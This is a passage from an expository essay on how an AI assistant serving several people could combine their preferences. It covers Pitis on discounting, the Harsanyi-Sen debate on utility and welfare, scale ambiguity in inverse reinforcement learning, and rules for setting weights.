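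|---|---|---|---|
| Games every day | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gardening every day | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Games today, gardening from tomorrow | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Games for two days, then gardening | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

With equal weights, the best plan is one day of games followed by gardening forever. But if the robot starts again with equal weights tomorrow, it faces the same table and chooses one more day of games. This repeats every day, so the robot never gardens and ends up with the plan it ranked last.

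Tossing a fair coin each day doesn't solve the problem. It would be worth 0.5 to Alice and 1.5 to Bob, whereas games today and gardening from tomorrow would be worth 0.5 to her and 2.7 to him. Giving Alice her share early is efficient because she minds waiting more than Bob does.

Pitis proves that no fixed weights can avoid this in general. He assumes the expected-utility axioms, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency, which means that the robot ranks tomorrow's options the same way today as it will tomorrow. Consider two plans that start with the same action today. Let d1 be how much better the first plan will be for Alice from tomorrow on, as she will judge it tomorrow, and let d2 be the same for Bob. Seen from today, these differences are worth 0.5d1 to Alice and 0.9d2 to Bob. By Harsanyi's theorem, the difference for the robot today is

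0.5w1d1 + 0.9w2d2.

But if the robot uses the same weights tomorrow and is dynamically consistent, the difference today must also equal its own discount factor, γ, times tomorrow's difference:

γ(w1d1 + w2d2).

These can match for all values of d1 and d2 only if γ equals both 0.5 and 0.9, or if one person has a weight of zero.

The solution is to multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor after every step. Weights that start at 1:1 become 0.5:0.9 on the second day. A day of games then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a day of gardening scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the robot works on the garden. On the third day the scores are 0.125 and 0.243, and the ratio of gardening's score to games' keeps growing after that. The robot therefore carries out the plan it chose on the first day.

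A reward in reinforcement learning is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. The robot's reward can't be Markovian here, because the same game with Alice counts for less relative to gardening as time passes. But Pitis shows that the robot can remember just one extra number for each person, instead of its whole history, to track how far that person's weight has changed.

Critch and Russell's robot also multiplies weights over time, but there Alice can raise her weight by predicting well. Here her weight falls relative to Bob's every day, whatever happens. After ten days, his weight is about 357 times hers, even though she enjoys the games as much as ever. This didn't bother her much on the first day, because the tenth day seemed far away. When that day arrives, she has good reason to ask for a new plan.

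Pitis regards this as a strong argument against insisting on dynamic consistency over long periods, since people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever. He suggests two compromises. The robot could return to the original weights after a fixed number of days, which would give Alice another day of games each time. Or it could use "historical discounting", which each day averages the weights inherited from the past with a fresh set.

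He tests historical discounting on a version of the example in which the taste for daily play gradually changes over the first ten steps into a taste for playing once every ten steps. When the inherited weights count for 98% of the average, the best plan is to play once, work for 50 steps and then play every ten steps. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.198, compared with 3.2 for playing once and then working forever, so the first day's planner gives up very little by letting later preferences count. With only fresh weights, the value falls to 2.635.

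Pitis leaves open whether there is an objectively correct discount factor. Using it for everyone would remove the conflict, but it is hard to see how the robot would find it. The robot can settle an argument about the colour of a cake by looking at the cake, but no similar observation would show that Alice is too impatient.

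## Sen's objection that the utilities do not measure welfare

Someone can accept every premise of Harsanyi's theorem and still deny that it supports utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to maximize total welfare, the sum of how well each person's life goes. Harsanyi's theorem adds up VNM utilities, which are derived from choices between gambles. In several papers from 1976 on, the economist Amartya Sen argued that these may be different quantities. In a 1986 passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, he called Harsanyi's result "primarily a representation theorem", meaning a theorem about how to express certain preferences in numbers. He objected that Harsanyi had no independent concept of individual utility, and so had not shown that social welfare is the sum of anything a classical utilitarian cares about.

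### Two cautious people

Suppose we could measure Alice's and Bob's welfare on a common scale from 0 to 100, and each person's VNM utility were the square root of their welfare. Each would then consider a certain welfare of 25 as good as a fair coin toss between 100 and 0, because the square root of 25 is 5, which is also the average of 10 and 0. The toss has an average welfare of 50, so both are cautious enough to give up half of that to avoid the risk. The expected-utility axioms allow people to be cautious about welfare, just as they allow people to be cautious about money.

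Their assistant gives equal weight to the two VNM utilities and has to choose between two plans for the summer.

| Plan | Alice's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total welfare | Sum of VNM utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City flat | 81 | 9 | 90 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Cottage | 49 | 36 | 85 | 7 + 6 = 13 |

A classical utilitarian would book the flat, but the assistant books the cottage. In terms of welfare, the assistant gives priority to whoever is worse off. Raising someone's welfare from 9 to 16 adds 1 to the assistant's sum, and so does raising it from 81 to 100, although the second gain is almost three times as large.

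This priority comes entirely from Alice's and Bob's attitudes to risk. If they loved risk, and their VNM utilities were the squares of their welfare, the flat would score 6,642 and the cottage 3,697. With the same equal weights, the assistant would then favour whoever was already better off. In neither case has anyone made a moral judgment about how much the worse off should count.

### Linear on one scale and curved on another

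We can describe the cautious pair's assistant as adding up their VNM utilities or as adding up the square roots of their welfare. The first formula is linear in utility and the second is curved in welfare, but the assistant makes the same choices under both. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, concludes that the linearity has no significance because it depends on whether we decide to use VNM utilities, and he thinks "the use of such representations is arbitrary".

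The earlier point that only affine rescaling leaves a person's preferences unchanged assumes that we keep evaluating lotteries by taking expected values. But the axioms concern only which lotteries a person prefers, and any numbers that put the lotteries in the right order represent those preferences correctly. For example, we could score each lottery by the guaranteed level of welfare that Alice would find equally good. The toss between 100 and 0 then scores 25 instead of 5. The new score is always the square of her expected VNM utility, so it puts every lottery in the same order as before.

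If we do this for Bob too, and also square the assistant's own utility, the formula u0 = u1 + u2 becomes

v0 = (√v1 + √v2)²,

where v1 and v2 are the new scores for Alice and Bob. The flat now scores 144 and the cottage 169, so the assistant still books the cottage.

Fleurbaey and Mongin treat Weymark's point and Sen's as separate problems. One could answer Weymark that VNM utilities are the convenient choice because they let us evaluate a lottery by averaging. That wouldn't answer Sen, because the utilities could be convenient to average without measuring how well anyone's life goes.

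### Sen's exchange with Harsanyi

In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), Sen imagines a judge who compares two outcomes for two people. The first gives them welfare levels of 2 and 5, and the second gives them 0 and 10. The second has the higher total, but the judge recommends the first. The judge's recommendations still obey the expected-utility axioms. The corresponding VNM numbers are 4 and 7 for the first outcome and 0 and 10 for the second, so the first has the higher sum, 11 to 10. The judge therefore maximizes a sum of VNM numbers while caring about how welfare is distributed.

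Sen was discussing a second argument of Harsanyi's, in which a judge chooses as if equally likely to become anyone affected. The VNM numbers in that argument describe the judge's own preferences, not Alice's and Bob's. The value of an outcome is then the value of that lottery over people, so Sen thinks calling it an average asserts very little. Fleurbaey and Mongin think his criticism applies equally to the theorem about unanimity. In that theorem, the numbers reflect Alice's and Bob's own caution, as in the square-root example.

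Harsanyi thought Sen wanted social welfare to depend on how unequal people's VNM utilities are. Sen replied that he had never proposed this, and that it would have been "grotesque". He accepted that VNM utilities must be added if the axioms hold. But he objected that whether to be a utilitarian is a moral question, which nobody can settle by defining utilities so that "the only operation they are good for is addition".

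In a rejoinder that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi accused Sen of wanting to choose policies as a utilitarian would while hiding this behind different words, an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". The accusation is fair when applied to two descriptions of the same assistant. But if there is a welfare scale like the one in the table, a classical utilitarian would book the flat while the assistant books the cottage, so they disagree about what to do as well as about words.

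### When a classical utilitarian faces risk

One way to defend Harsanyi is to assume that VNM utilities and welfare match. In 2002 Mongin proposed an axiom that links choices between gambles to the sizes of welfare differences. Under this axiom, Alice can be indifferent between a certain 25 and a fair toss between 100 and 0 only if the gain from 25 to 100 equals the loss from 25 to 0. In the square-root example the gain is 75 and the loss is 25, so the axiom rules out people like Alice. Fleurbaey and Mongin think this begs the question and look for an indirect argument instead.

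Fleurbaey and Mongin begin with the independent concept of welfare that Sen asked for. Each person has a level of welfare, comparable between people, and a classical utilitarian ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin assume only that a person's welfare and VNM utility rank these outcomes in the same order, a condition the square root meets. Their main assumption is that the classical utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference. Harsanyi requires every decision-maker to satisfy both, so they think he could hardly exempt a utilitarian.

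This assumption already excludes the square-root example:

1. A welfare of 100 for Alice and 0 for Bob has the same total as 0 for Alice and 100 for Bob, and as 50 for each. The utilitarian is indifferent between all three.
2. By independence, a fair toss between the two unequal outcomes is as good as either of them, so it is as good as 50 for each.
3. Alice and Bob each find this toss exactly as good as a certain 25. By Pareto indifference, the utilitarian must find it as good as 25 for each.
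4. The utilitarian must therefore be indifferent between 50 for each and 25 for each, although the first has twice the total welfare.

The general proof uses small transfers of welfare. Moving one unit from Alice to Bob leaves total welfare unchanged, so the utilitarian's own VNM utility is unchanged too. By Harsanyi's theorem, that utility is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's VNM utilities, so her weighted loss must equal his weighted gain. If Alice starts from a different welfare level and Bob from the same level as before, his gain is the same, so her loss must be the same too. This holds for a transfer of any size, so a given change in Alice's welfare changes her VNM utility by the same amount wherever she starts. Her VNM utility must therefore be an affine rescaling of her welfare, and the same reasoning applies to Bob.

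Fleurbaey and Mongin then apply Harsanyi's theorem a second time, to any decider who satisfies its premises, such as the shared assistant. The decider's utility is a weighted sum of individuals' VNM utilities, so it is now also a weighted sum of their welfare. The weights may be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin admit is a weakness from a utilitarian's point of view, but they consider measuring welfare the decisive step.

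The proof requires outcomes that vary continuously, so that there are enough transfers to compare. With only the four outings, welfare and VNM utilities can still fail to match. Suppose the concert, museum, boat trip and hike give Alice welfare of 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0, and Bob 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Total welfare ranks the museum first, followed by the concert, the boat trip and the hike. Their original VNM utilities, with weights of 1.1 for Alice and 1 for Bob, give the same order. The utilitarian's ranking therefore extends to lotteries without trouble, even though Alice's welfare isn't an affine rescaling of her VNM utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. Fleurbaey and Mongin's second version of the theorem covers cases like this, but it requires the utilitarian to add up the welfare that people get from lotteries, not just from outcomes. They doubt that the classical utilitarians would have been comfortable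 with that.

A defender of Sen should reject the assumption that a classical utilitarian respects Pareto indifference between lotteries. Someone who cares only about total welfare could rank lotteries by expected total welfare, which satisfies all the expected-utility axioms. The toss in the proof has an expected total welfare of 100, while giving Alice and Bob 25 each yields a total of 50. This utilitarian prefers the toss even though Alice and Bob are indifferent, because he takes their indifference to show how much they dislike risk rather than how well their lives would go.

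But this rejects one of Harsanyi's premises, and Sen's objection was supposed to hold even if we grant them all. (Sen also questioned the axioms, citing Diamond's worry about fair procedures.) If we grant the premises, and people are cautious about welfare, the theorem becomes an argument against classical utilitarianism. Greaves herself concludes that if "well-being" definitely refers to a scale that doesn't match VNM utility, Harsanyi has proved that even weighted utilitarianism is false.

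### Whether there was a welfare scale to miss

Greaves agrees that nothing in decision theory shows that VNM utility matches well-being, but she denies that "well-being" had a precise enough meaning to pick out a scale that VNM utility could match or fail to match.

She compares the word to "size" as applied to boxes. Suppose someone storing cubic packages asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which, so the question has no answer until someone chooses a meaning.

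Greaves suggests that "well-being" was similarly imprecise before decision theory developed in the 1940s. People could often say which of two lives was better, but their usage didn't determine whether one improvement was twice as large as another. Harsanyi chose a scale that fits the existing usage and makes it more precise, much as a physicist after Einstein might decide to use "mass" to mean rest mass. On that scale, his theorem supports weighted utilitarianism. In her view, he should have explained that he was making a choice, but he didn't overlook a fact.

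She also considers three other scales that Harsanyi's critics could have in mind. If welfare is happiness, we could count the distinct levels of happiness between two states, or use whatever physical quantity underlies happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. If health, housing and education each contributed to a life independently of the others, we could use the scale on which their contributions add up, but she doesn't find that independence plausible. The first two scales might not measure what matters. For example, there might be many more levels of happiness between two very good states than between two bad ones, even if the two gaps seem equally large. A VNM scale at least comes from judgments about which prospects are better, so Greaves tentatively concludes that the word "welfare" is more likely to refer to it, or to be indeterminate, than to refer to one of the other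 scales.

John Broome holds a similar view. In a 2008 passage that Greaves quotes, he doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another. Greaves notes that this could mean "well-being" originally conveyed only a ranking, in which case Harsanyi changed its meaning instead of sharpening it.

Broome, like Mathias Risse, has also argued that the theory of measurement can answer Sen. Expected-utility theory includes both a preference ranking and an operation, mixing lotteries, that resembles laying rods end to end to measure length. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of the theory, but he doesn't think it provides a compelling moral reason to use VNM utility. The comparison with length helps to show why. We could record lengths so that laying two rods end to end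 multiplied their numbers instead of adding them, and still describe the rods correctly. Weymark also points out that another of Broome's proposals, which compares how strongly people prefer things, goes beyond the expected-utility axioms.

The two main defences of Harsanyi conflict. Fleurbaey and Mongin need a welfare scale that exists independently of gambles, and Greaves objects that until something fixes its meaning, their extra symbols are "just so much uninterpreted mathematics". A defender of Sen would reject Greaves's claim that no such scale exists. In Sen's conversation, the judge bases the welfare numbers on introspection, which Greaves thinks is too little to give them a definite meaning. Her reply is strong against a critic who can't say what the numbers measure, but weaker against one who can, such as a doctor who cares about days without pain. The doctor must still decide whether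 to add up those days or the patients' VNM utilities, and a choice of words won't settle that.

### An assistant that serves preferences

Sen's objection doesn't change how an assistant whose task is to satisfy preferences must rank lotteries. Harsanyi's premises don't involve welfare, so his conclusion holds whatever VNM utilities measure.

An assistant that maximized total welfare instead would sometimes fail at its task. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Alice's original utilities for the four outings are the square roots of her welfare, and Bob's equal his. The museum's utility of 0.8 for Alice corresponds to a welfare of 0.64, and the boat trip's 0.5 to a welfare of 0.25. Total welfare is 1 for the concert, 0.94 for the museum, 0.75 for the boat trip and 1 for the hike. The assistant would book the concert or the hike, although the museum has the highest sum of VNM utilities. It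 would also prefer a coin toss between the concert and the hike, with an expected total of 1, to the boat trip, although Alice and Bob are each indifferent between the two. It would sometimes act against both their wishes, as in Mennen's example of the free dinner.

A developer who wanted to maximize welfare would also need evidence other than people's choices, because Alice would choose the same lotteries whether the museum gave her a welfare of 0.64 or 0.8.

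The developer can't, however, assume that the assistant's sum is total welfare. Defining welfare as getting what one prefers doesn't help, because a person's preferences rank outcomes without showing how much better one is for that person than another. Alice might insist on a high chance of the concert before giving up the museum, either because she loves the museum or because she hates risk. The developer could follow Greaves and stipulate that "welfare" means VNM utility, but users who read that an assistant maximizes their total welfare are unlikely to understand the word that way.

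Equal weights don't guarantee equal concern either, even when both people's scales have the same endpoints. Suppose the assistant has 100 hours to divide, and each hour adds 1 to the welfare of whoever gets it. Alice's VNM utility is the square root of her welfare, and Bob's is a tenth of his, so both run from 0 to 10. With equal weights, the assistant gives Alice 25 hours and Bob 75. The sum of their utilities is then 5 + 7.5 = 12.5, compared with about 12.1 for an equal split. Alice gets a third as much help as Bob because she is more cautious, even though dividing the hours involves no risk. To split them equally, the assistant would have to give her about 1.4 times his weight. If she became as willing to take risks as Bob, so that her utility was also a tenth of her welfare, every division would have the same sum, and equal weights would no longer favour Bob. Sen also worried that the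 weights might depend on the utilities being added.

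## Why inferred rewards have no common scale

An assistant that learns by watching Alice has to infer what she wants from what she does, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call its main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal. One of them gives every action the same reward, which makes anything Alice does optimal.

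Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward function that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives as sharply as possible. Their method needs a cap on the size of the rewards, because multiplying them all by ten makes every gap ten times wider. With two users, the cap therefore helps determine how much each person counts.

Inverse reinforcement learning works well when the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that Google Maps used it to learn route preferences from 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A recommended route only needs a higher reward than the other routes for the same journey, and doubling all the rewards doesn't change which route has the highest.

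### What perfect choices reveal

Suppose first that Alice never makes a mistake. If the assistant only sees her pick the concert from a list, it learns that the concert is her favourite but not how much she prefers it to the other options. If it sees her choose between enough gambles, it can recover her utilities up to affine rescaling, as in the earlier construction of VNM utility.

Tasks with several steps leave more open. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider someone who ranks every lottery over whole sequences of events. Even this complete ranking leaves the rewards for individual steps undetermined in three ways. We can multiply them all by a positive number, assign anything we like to steps that can never occur, or apply potential shaping, which changes the rewards to

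R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here, s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ assigns a number to each situation. It must be 0 wherever the task ends and have the same value at every possible starting point.

Suppose Alice can take the bus straight to the museum or walk there through a park, and her discount factor is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 in the park and 0 everywhere else.

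| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 4 | 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 |
| Park to museum | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Home to museum by bus | 12 | 12 |

The walk is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 under the original rewards and 13 + 0.9 × 0 = 13 after shaping. Alice walks either way, but under the original rewards she mostly wants to reach the museum, while under the shaped ones she loves the park and gets nothing from going on to the museum.

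The same cancellation happens on longer routes, because Φ subtracts when Alice leaves a place what it added when she arrived, so every plan from the same starting point changes by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied such changes to the reward as a way to give a learning agent hints, and traced some well-known bugs to hints without this form. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an example from 1998 in which a simulated cyclist rode in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal and didn't penalize it for riding away. A potential would have subtracted the reward on the return half of each circle.

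Shaping becomes a problem if circumstances change. Suppose the path from the park to the museum closes. Under the original rewards, Alice should take the bus, which is worth 12, because the walk to the park is worth only 4. Under the shaped rewards, she should walk to the park, which is worth 13. An assistant that had watched only her usual trips couldn't know which set of rewards was right.

The unknown scale, rather than shaping, prevents the assistant from adding up Alice's and Bob's rewards. As long as they share a discount factor and their circumstances don't change, shaping either person's rewards adds the same amount to the total for every plan, so the plans keep their ranking. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Shaping is harmless here by that standard, but an unknown scale can change which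 plan ranks first, as the earlier switch from the museum to the concert showed.

### Noisy choices

Real people are inconsistent, and the usual model makes the probability that a person chooses x over y

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(u(x) − u(y)))).

This is the logistic function of b times the gap in utility. The number b measures consistency. At b = 0 the person chooses at random, and when b is large the person picks the better option almost every time.

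Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians and machine-learning researchers reached the same formula but interpret its randomness differently. In econometrics, Bob always picks what he wants most at that moment, but an observer can't see everything that affects him, such as his mood. In inverse reinforcement learning, the randomness is part of the model of how he chooses, and researchers often read it as a measure of how good he is at getting what he wants.

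Surprisingly, inconsistency can tell the assistant more than perfect choice does. If Alice always chose the museum over the boat trip, the gap could be any size. If she chooses it about 95% of the time, we can rearrange the formula to get

b(u(museum) − u(boat trip)) = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 3.

If we know b, we know the gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with b given and unlimited data, noisy comparisons between all possible pieces of behaviour determine every reward that could be received. They caution that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, suppose someone picks one option 99% of the time in one comparison and 60% of the time in another. The first gap is about 11 times the second under the logistic curve, but about 9 times under a normal curve, another common choice.

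If we don't know b, the data fix only the product of b and the reward gap. A gap of 0.3 with b = 10 predicts the same choices as a gap of 3 with b = 1, so a careful player with little at stake can behave exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, face this problem when inferring players' payoffs in competitive games. They get a unique answer by assuming the overall size of the payoffs. When they tested assumed sizes that were wrong by factors of up to ten, they still recovered the relative importance of different features accurately. That is often enough to model one player's behaviour, but the assistant needs the overall size to compare Alice with Bob.

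Watching people in more situations doesn't help with this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward function f that fits a noisy policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and λ is the noise level, which corresponds to 1/b. The function v can assign any number to each situation, and E[v(s′)] is its average over what might happen next. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments determines f up to a constant. This would settle whether Alice loves the park or the museum. But they assume λ is known. If we double λ and v, f doubles too, and the formula still predicts the same choices in both environments.

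Newer work has refined the result, but the limit remains. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that noisy choices depend only on differences between the values of the available actions, so a convention is needed to pick one reward function from those that fit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis beyond finite sets of situations and actions to much more general ones, and finds the same ambiguity from shaping. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, rescaling the rewards may be undetectable if the noise is rescaled to match.

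### A careful chooser and an erratic one

Developers often avoid the problem by setting b to 1. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual model does this implicitly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice as using one fixed value for how noisy people's feedback is overall.

Suppose that Alice's and Bob's original utilities, which run from 0 to 1, happen to be on the right scales to compare. Alice answers the assistant's questions carefully, with b = 10. Bob answers on his phone while cooking, with b = 2. She chooses the museum over the boat trip 95% of the time, and he chooses the boat trip over the museum 60% of the time. An assistant that assumes b = 1 for both infers these utilities:

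| Outing | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Museum | 8 | 0.6 | 8.6 |
| Boat trip | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hike | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The assistant books the concert, Bob's least favourite outing. With the original utilities, it would have booked the museum. It gave Alice five times Bob's weight because her answers were five times as consistent, although nobody had chosen that weighting. If Bob had answered as carefully as Alice, the museum would have won by 11 to 10. In this example, the concert wins whenever Alice's b is more than 1.5 times Bob's.

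How consistently Bob chooses is fair evidence of how much he cares when we compare two of his own choices, made equally carefully. If he picks the hike over the concert 88% of the time and the boat trip over the museum 60% of the time, the gap in reward is probably larger for the first pair. Comparing Bob with Alice this way requires them to have the same b. On the econometric interpretation, this means that influences the assistant can't see, such as moods, must matter equally to both. That might be roughly true of similar people using the same app, but the assistant can't confirm it from their choices alone.

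The way people give feedback also affects the scale of the inferred reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that demonstrating a task can be much harder than comparing two attempts at it. If Alice answers comparison questions while Bob demonstrates what he wants, Bob may seem to care less only because his task was harder.

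Dividing each person's inferred utilities by the gap in utility between their best and worst outings would remove b from the table. But a developer has to choose this normalization rule, because the assistant can't learn it from the data.

### Several hypotheses about one person

The problem of scale can arise even with only one user. An assistant is usually unsure what Alice's reward function is, so it considers several and gives each a probability. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, evaluate their method by averaging the possible reward functions, weighted by probability, and measuring how well a robot does if it maximizes the average.

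Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice prefers the museum to the boat trip and a 40% chance of the reverse. If it scores the better outing 1 and the worse one 0 under each hypothesis, the museum averages 0.6 and the boat trip 0.4. If it doubles the scores under the second hypothesis, the boat trip averages 0.8 and wins. The doubled scores represent the same preferences, and the predicted choices also stay the same if b is halved under that hypothesis. Averaging over the two hypotheses is like adding the utilities of two principals with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and it also requires a common scale.

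If the developer uses the same b for every hypothesis, the doubled rewards become testable because they predict more consistent choices. But assuming b in effect assumes the scale. If the developer is also unsure of b, the inferred scale depends on which combinations of b and reward function seemed likely beforehand.

Some uncertainty about Alice doesn't cause this problem. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether she gets seasick. Alice can compare both "boat trip, seasick" and "boat trip, well" with the museum in gambles, so both outcomes have a place on her own scale. The problem arises when the hypotheses disagree about what she cares about, because each hypothesis then has its own scale.

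Once Bob is added, the developer also has to decide whether to rescale scores before or after averaging them. Suppose the assistant is certain that Bob prefers the boat trip, and scores it 1 for him and the museum 0. Adding these to Alice's averages of 0.6 for the museum and 0.4 for the boat trip gives the boat trip 1.4 and the museum 0.6, so the boat trip wins. If the assistant rescales Alice's averages to 1 and 0 before adding Bob's scores, the outings tie. The assistant's guess about Alice's preference, though only slightly better than even, then counts as much as Bob's known preference.

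### Other evidence of intensity

Ghosal and colleagues measure b directly by giving people a reward function to pursue, such as points for crossing squares of certain colours, and seeing how consistently they pursue it. In simulations, they used four such reward functions and asked for feedback five times on each. When feedback was very noisy, inferences using the measured b were much better than those assuming b = 1, and almost as good as those using the true value. Overestimating b did more harm than underestimating it, because a robot that overestimated b treated people's mistakes as strong evidence of what they wanted.

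In principle, this corrects the table above. If two options differ by 0.2 points, and Alice picks the better one 88% of the time and Bob picks it 60% of the time, their values of b are about 10 and 2. Dividing each person's inferred rewards by their b recovers the original utilities. But this method assumes that each person chooses as consistently between real outings as in the game, and that a point matters equally to both. Bob might choose less consistently in the game because he cares less about points.

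Measuring preferences by willingness to pay removes b. Suppose that b times Alice's utility gap is 3, and that each £1 off the price of the boat trip lowers this figure by 0.1. She is willing to pay about £30 more for the museum, however consistent she is, because b multiplies both numbers and cancels out. If each £1 off the museum lowers Bob's figure of 0.4 by 0.02, the boat trip is worth £20 more to him. But to compare £30 with £20, we must assume that a pound is worth the same to both. If Bob is poorer, and a pound matters twice as much to him as to Alice, he would pay only £10 for a gain in utility that she would pay £20 for.

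Some questions can be answered without a common scale. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes which found that lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol could make most citizens better off. We can count the people who gain without comparing their gains to anyone else's, but we need a common scale to judge whether those gains outweigh other people's losses.

Effort, like payment, can indicate how much someone cares about an outcome. If Bob would queue for an hour to get on the boat and Alice would queue for ten minutes to get into the museum, this suggests that Bob cares more, provided that an hour of queuing is equally hard on both of them. It probably isn't if Bob is retired and Alice has a small child with her.

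Response times can help to separate how cautious a person is from how strong their preference is. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, noisy evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. A cautious person has a high threshold and takes longer, while evidence builds up quickly for someone with a strong preference. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally consistent, but Alice takes four times as long to decide. The model then implies that Bob's evidence builds up twice as fast. To conclude that his preference is twice as strong, we have to assume that the noise is the same for both people and that a given gap in utility makes evidence build up at the same speed in each. The second assumption may be false, because Bob may simply think faster.

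Asking people to rate their preferences out of ten is easier, but the ratings are comparable only if Alice's eight means the same as Bob's and neither exaggerates. Physiological measurements, such as heart rate, are harder to fake, but we still have to assume that the same reading indicates the same strength of preference in different people. A racing heart on the boat may also mean that Bob is frightened.

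Skalse and colleagues show that combining sources of data reduces ambiguity when each resolves something the other leaves open. Similarly, a developer could check one signal of intensity against another. Bob's low income would distort what he pays for the boat trip but not how he rates it, and his habit of giving everything a nine would distort his ratings but not how long he queues. If his payments, ratings and queuing time all suggested that he cares more than Alice, the case for giving his preference more weight would be stronger than if the developer had only one of these signals.

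## Rules for setting the weights

People's choices don't put their utilities on a common scale, so the developer has to choose one before the weights mean anything. If we double all of Alice's utilities and halve her weight, the assistant makes the same decisions. In the earlier example, the assistant gave Alice a weight of 3.7 and Bob a weight of 2.8. If we multiply her utilities by 3.7 and his by 2.8, a weight of 1 for each of them produces the same decisions.

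Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, derives a weighted sum with positive weights, then uses this freedom to absorb each weight into that person's utility, which leaves a plain sum. He admits that whatever was undecided about the weights is now undecided about the utilities. Choosing weights and choosing scales are the same task, so most rules for setting weights are normalization rules, which pick a scale for each person's utility and then add the utilities.

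### Sen's objection about the weights

Sen wanted an axiomatic argument for utilitarianism in which the weights are "determined independently of the utility functions to be aggregated", and preferably all equal to 1. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, quotes and agrees with this objection. Harsanyi's theorem covers only a single profile (one utility function for each person), so it allows new weights whenever Bob's tastes change.

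Mongin rejects the shortcut of rescaling the utilities until the weights come out equal, as we just did, because no axiom licenses this step.

Mongin's own solution refines the many-profile theorem he had proved with Coulhon. That theorem required the assistant's utility for a lottery to depend only on the utilities people assign to it. Mongin weakens this, requiring that the assistant's ranking of two lotteries depend only on the utilities people assign to those two. If the ranking also obeys the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference for every profile, and there are at least three outcomes, one set of weights again applies to all profiles. The weights are equal if swapping people's utilities never changes the ranking.

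The proof first shows that the assistant's ranking of lotteries depends only on their values to Alice and Bob. Suppose the museum is worth 0.8 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob in one profile, and the boat trip has the same values in another. Mongin constructs a third profile in which both outings have these values. Pareto indifference makes them equally good there, and the assumption about pairs of lotteries extends the result to the other two profiles. The assistant therefore ranks pairs of numbers in the same way for every profile. Since this ranking obeys the expected-utility axioms, it must come from a weighted sum, much as in the graph-paper proof.

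Like the earlier version, this answers Sen's objection only for utilities that are already on comparable scales, because multiplying just Alice's utilities can change the ranking. Mongin also proves that if we require the ranking to stay the same under such rescaling and assume strong Pareto, one person is a dictator, meaning the assistant always follows that person's strict preferences. Suppose the assistant accepts a trade that raises Alice's utility by 3 and lowers Bob's by 1. If we multiply Bob's utilities by 100, the trade lowers his utility by 100, although his preferences are the same. An assistant that gives any weight to both people will reject the trade if the multiplier is large enough.

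Some critics find the argument circular, because it seems to assume the comparisons between people that it is supposed to justify. Broome traces the assumption to completeness, the requirement that the assistant can rank any two options. If it can rank options where Alice gains and Bob loses, it must already be comparing her gain with his loss in some way. On his view, the theorem then shows that this comparison must be utilitarian. Mongin largely agrees, but thinks part of the assumption comes from using utility numbers instead of preferences as the rule's inputs.

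*A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, a later paper by d'Aspremont and Mongin, makes the role of the utility numbers easier to see by keeping everyone's preferences fixed and varying only the utility functions that represent them. To apply the theorem to real people, someone has to pick one utility function for each person.

### Why a scale needs other options

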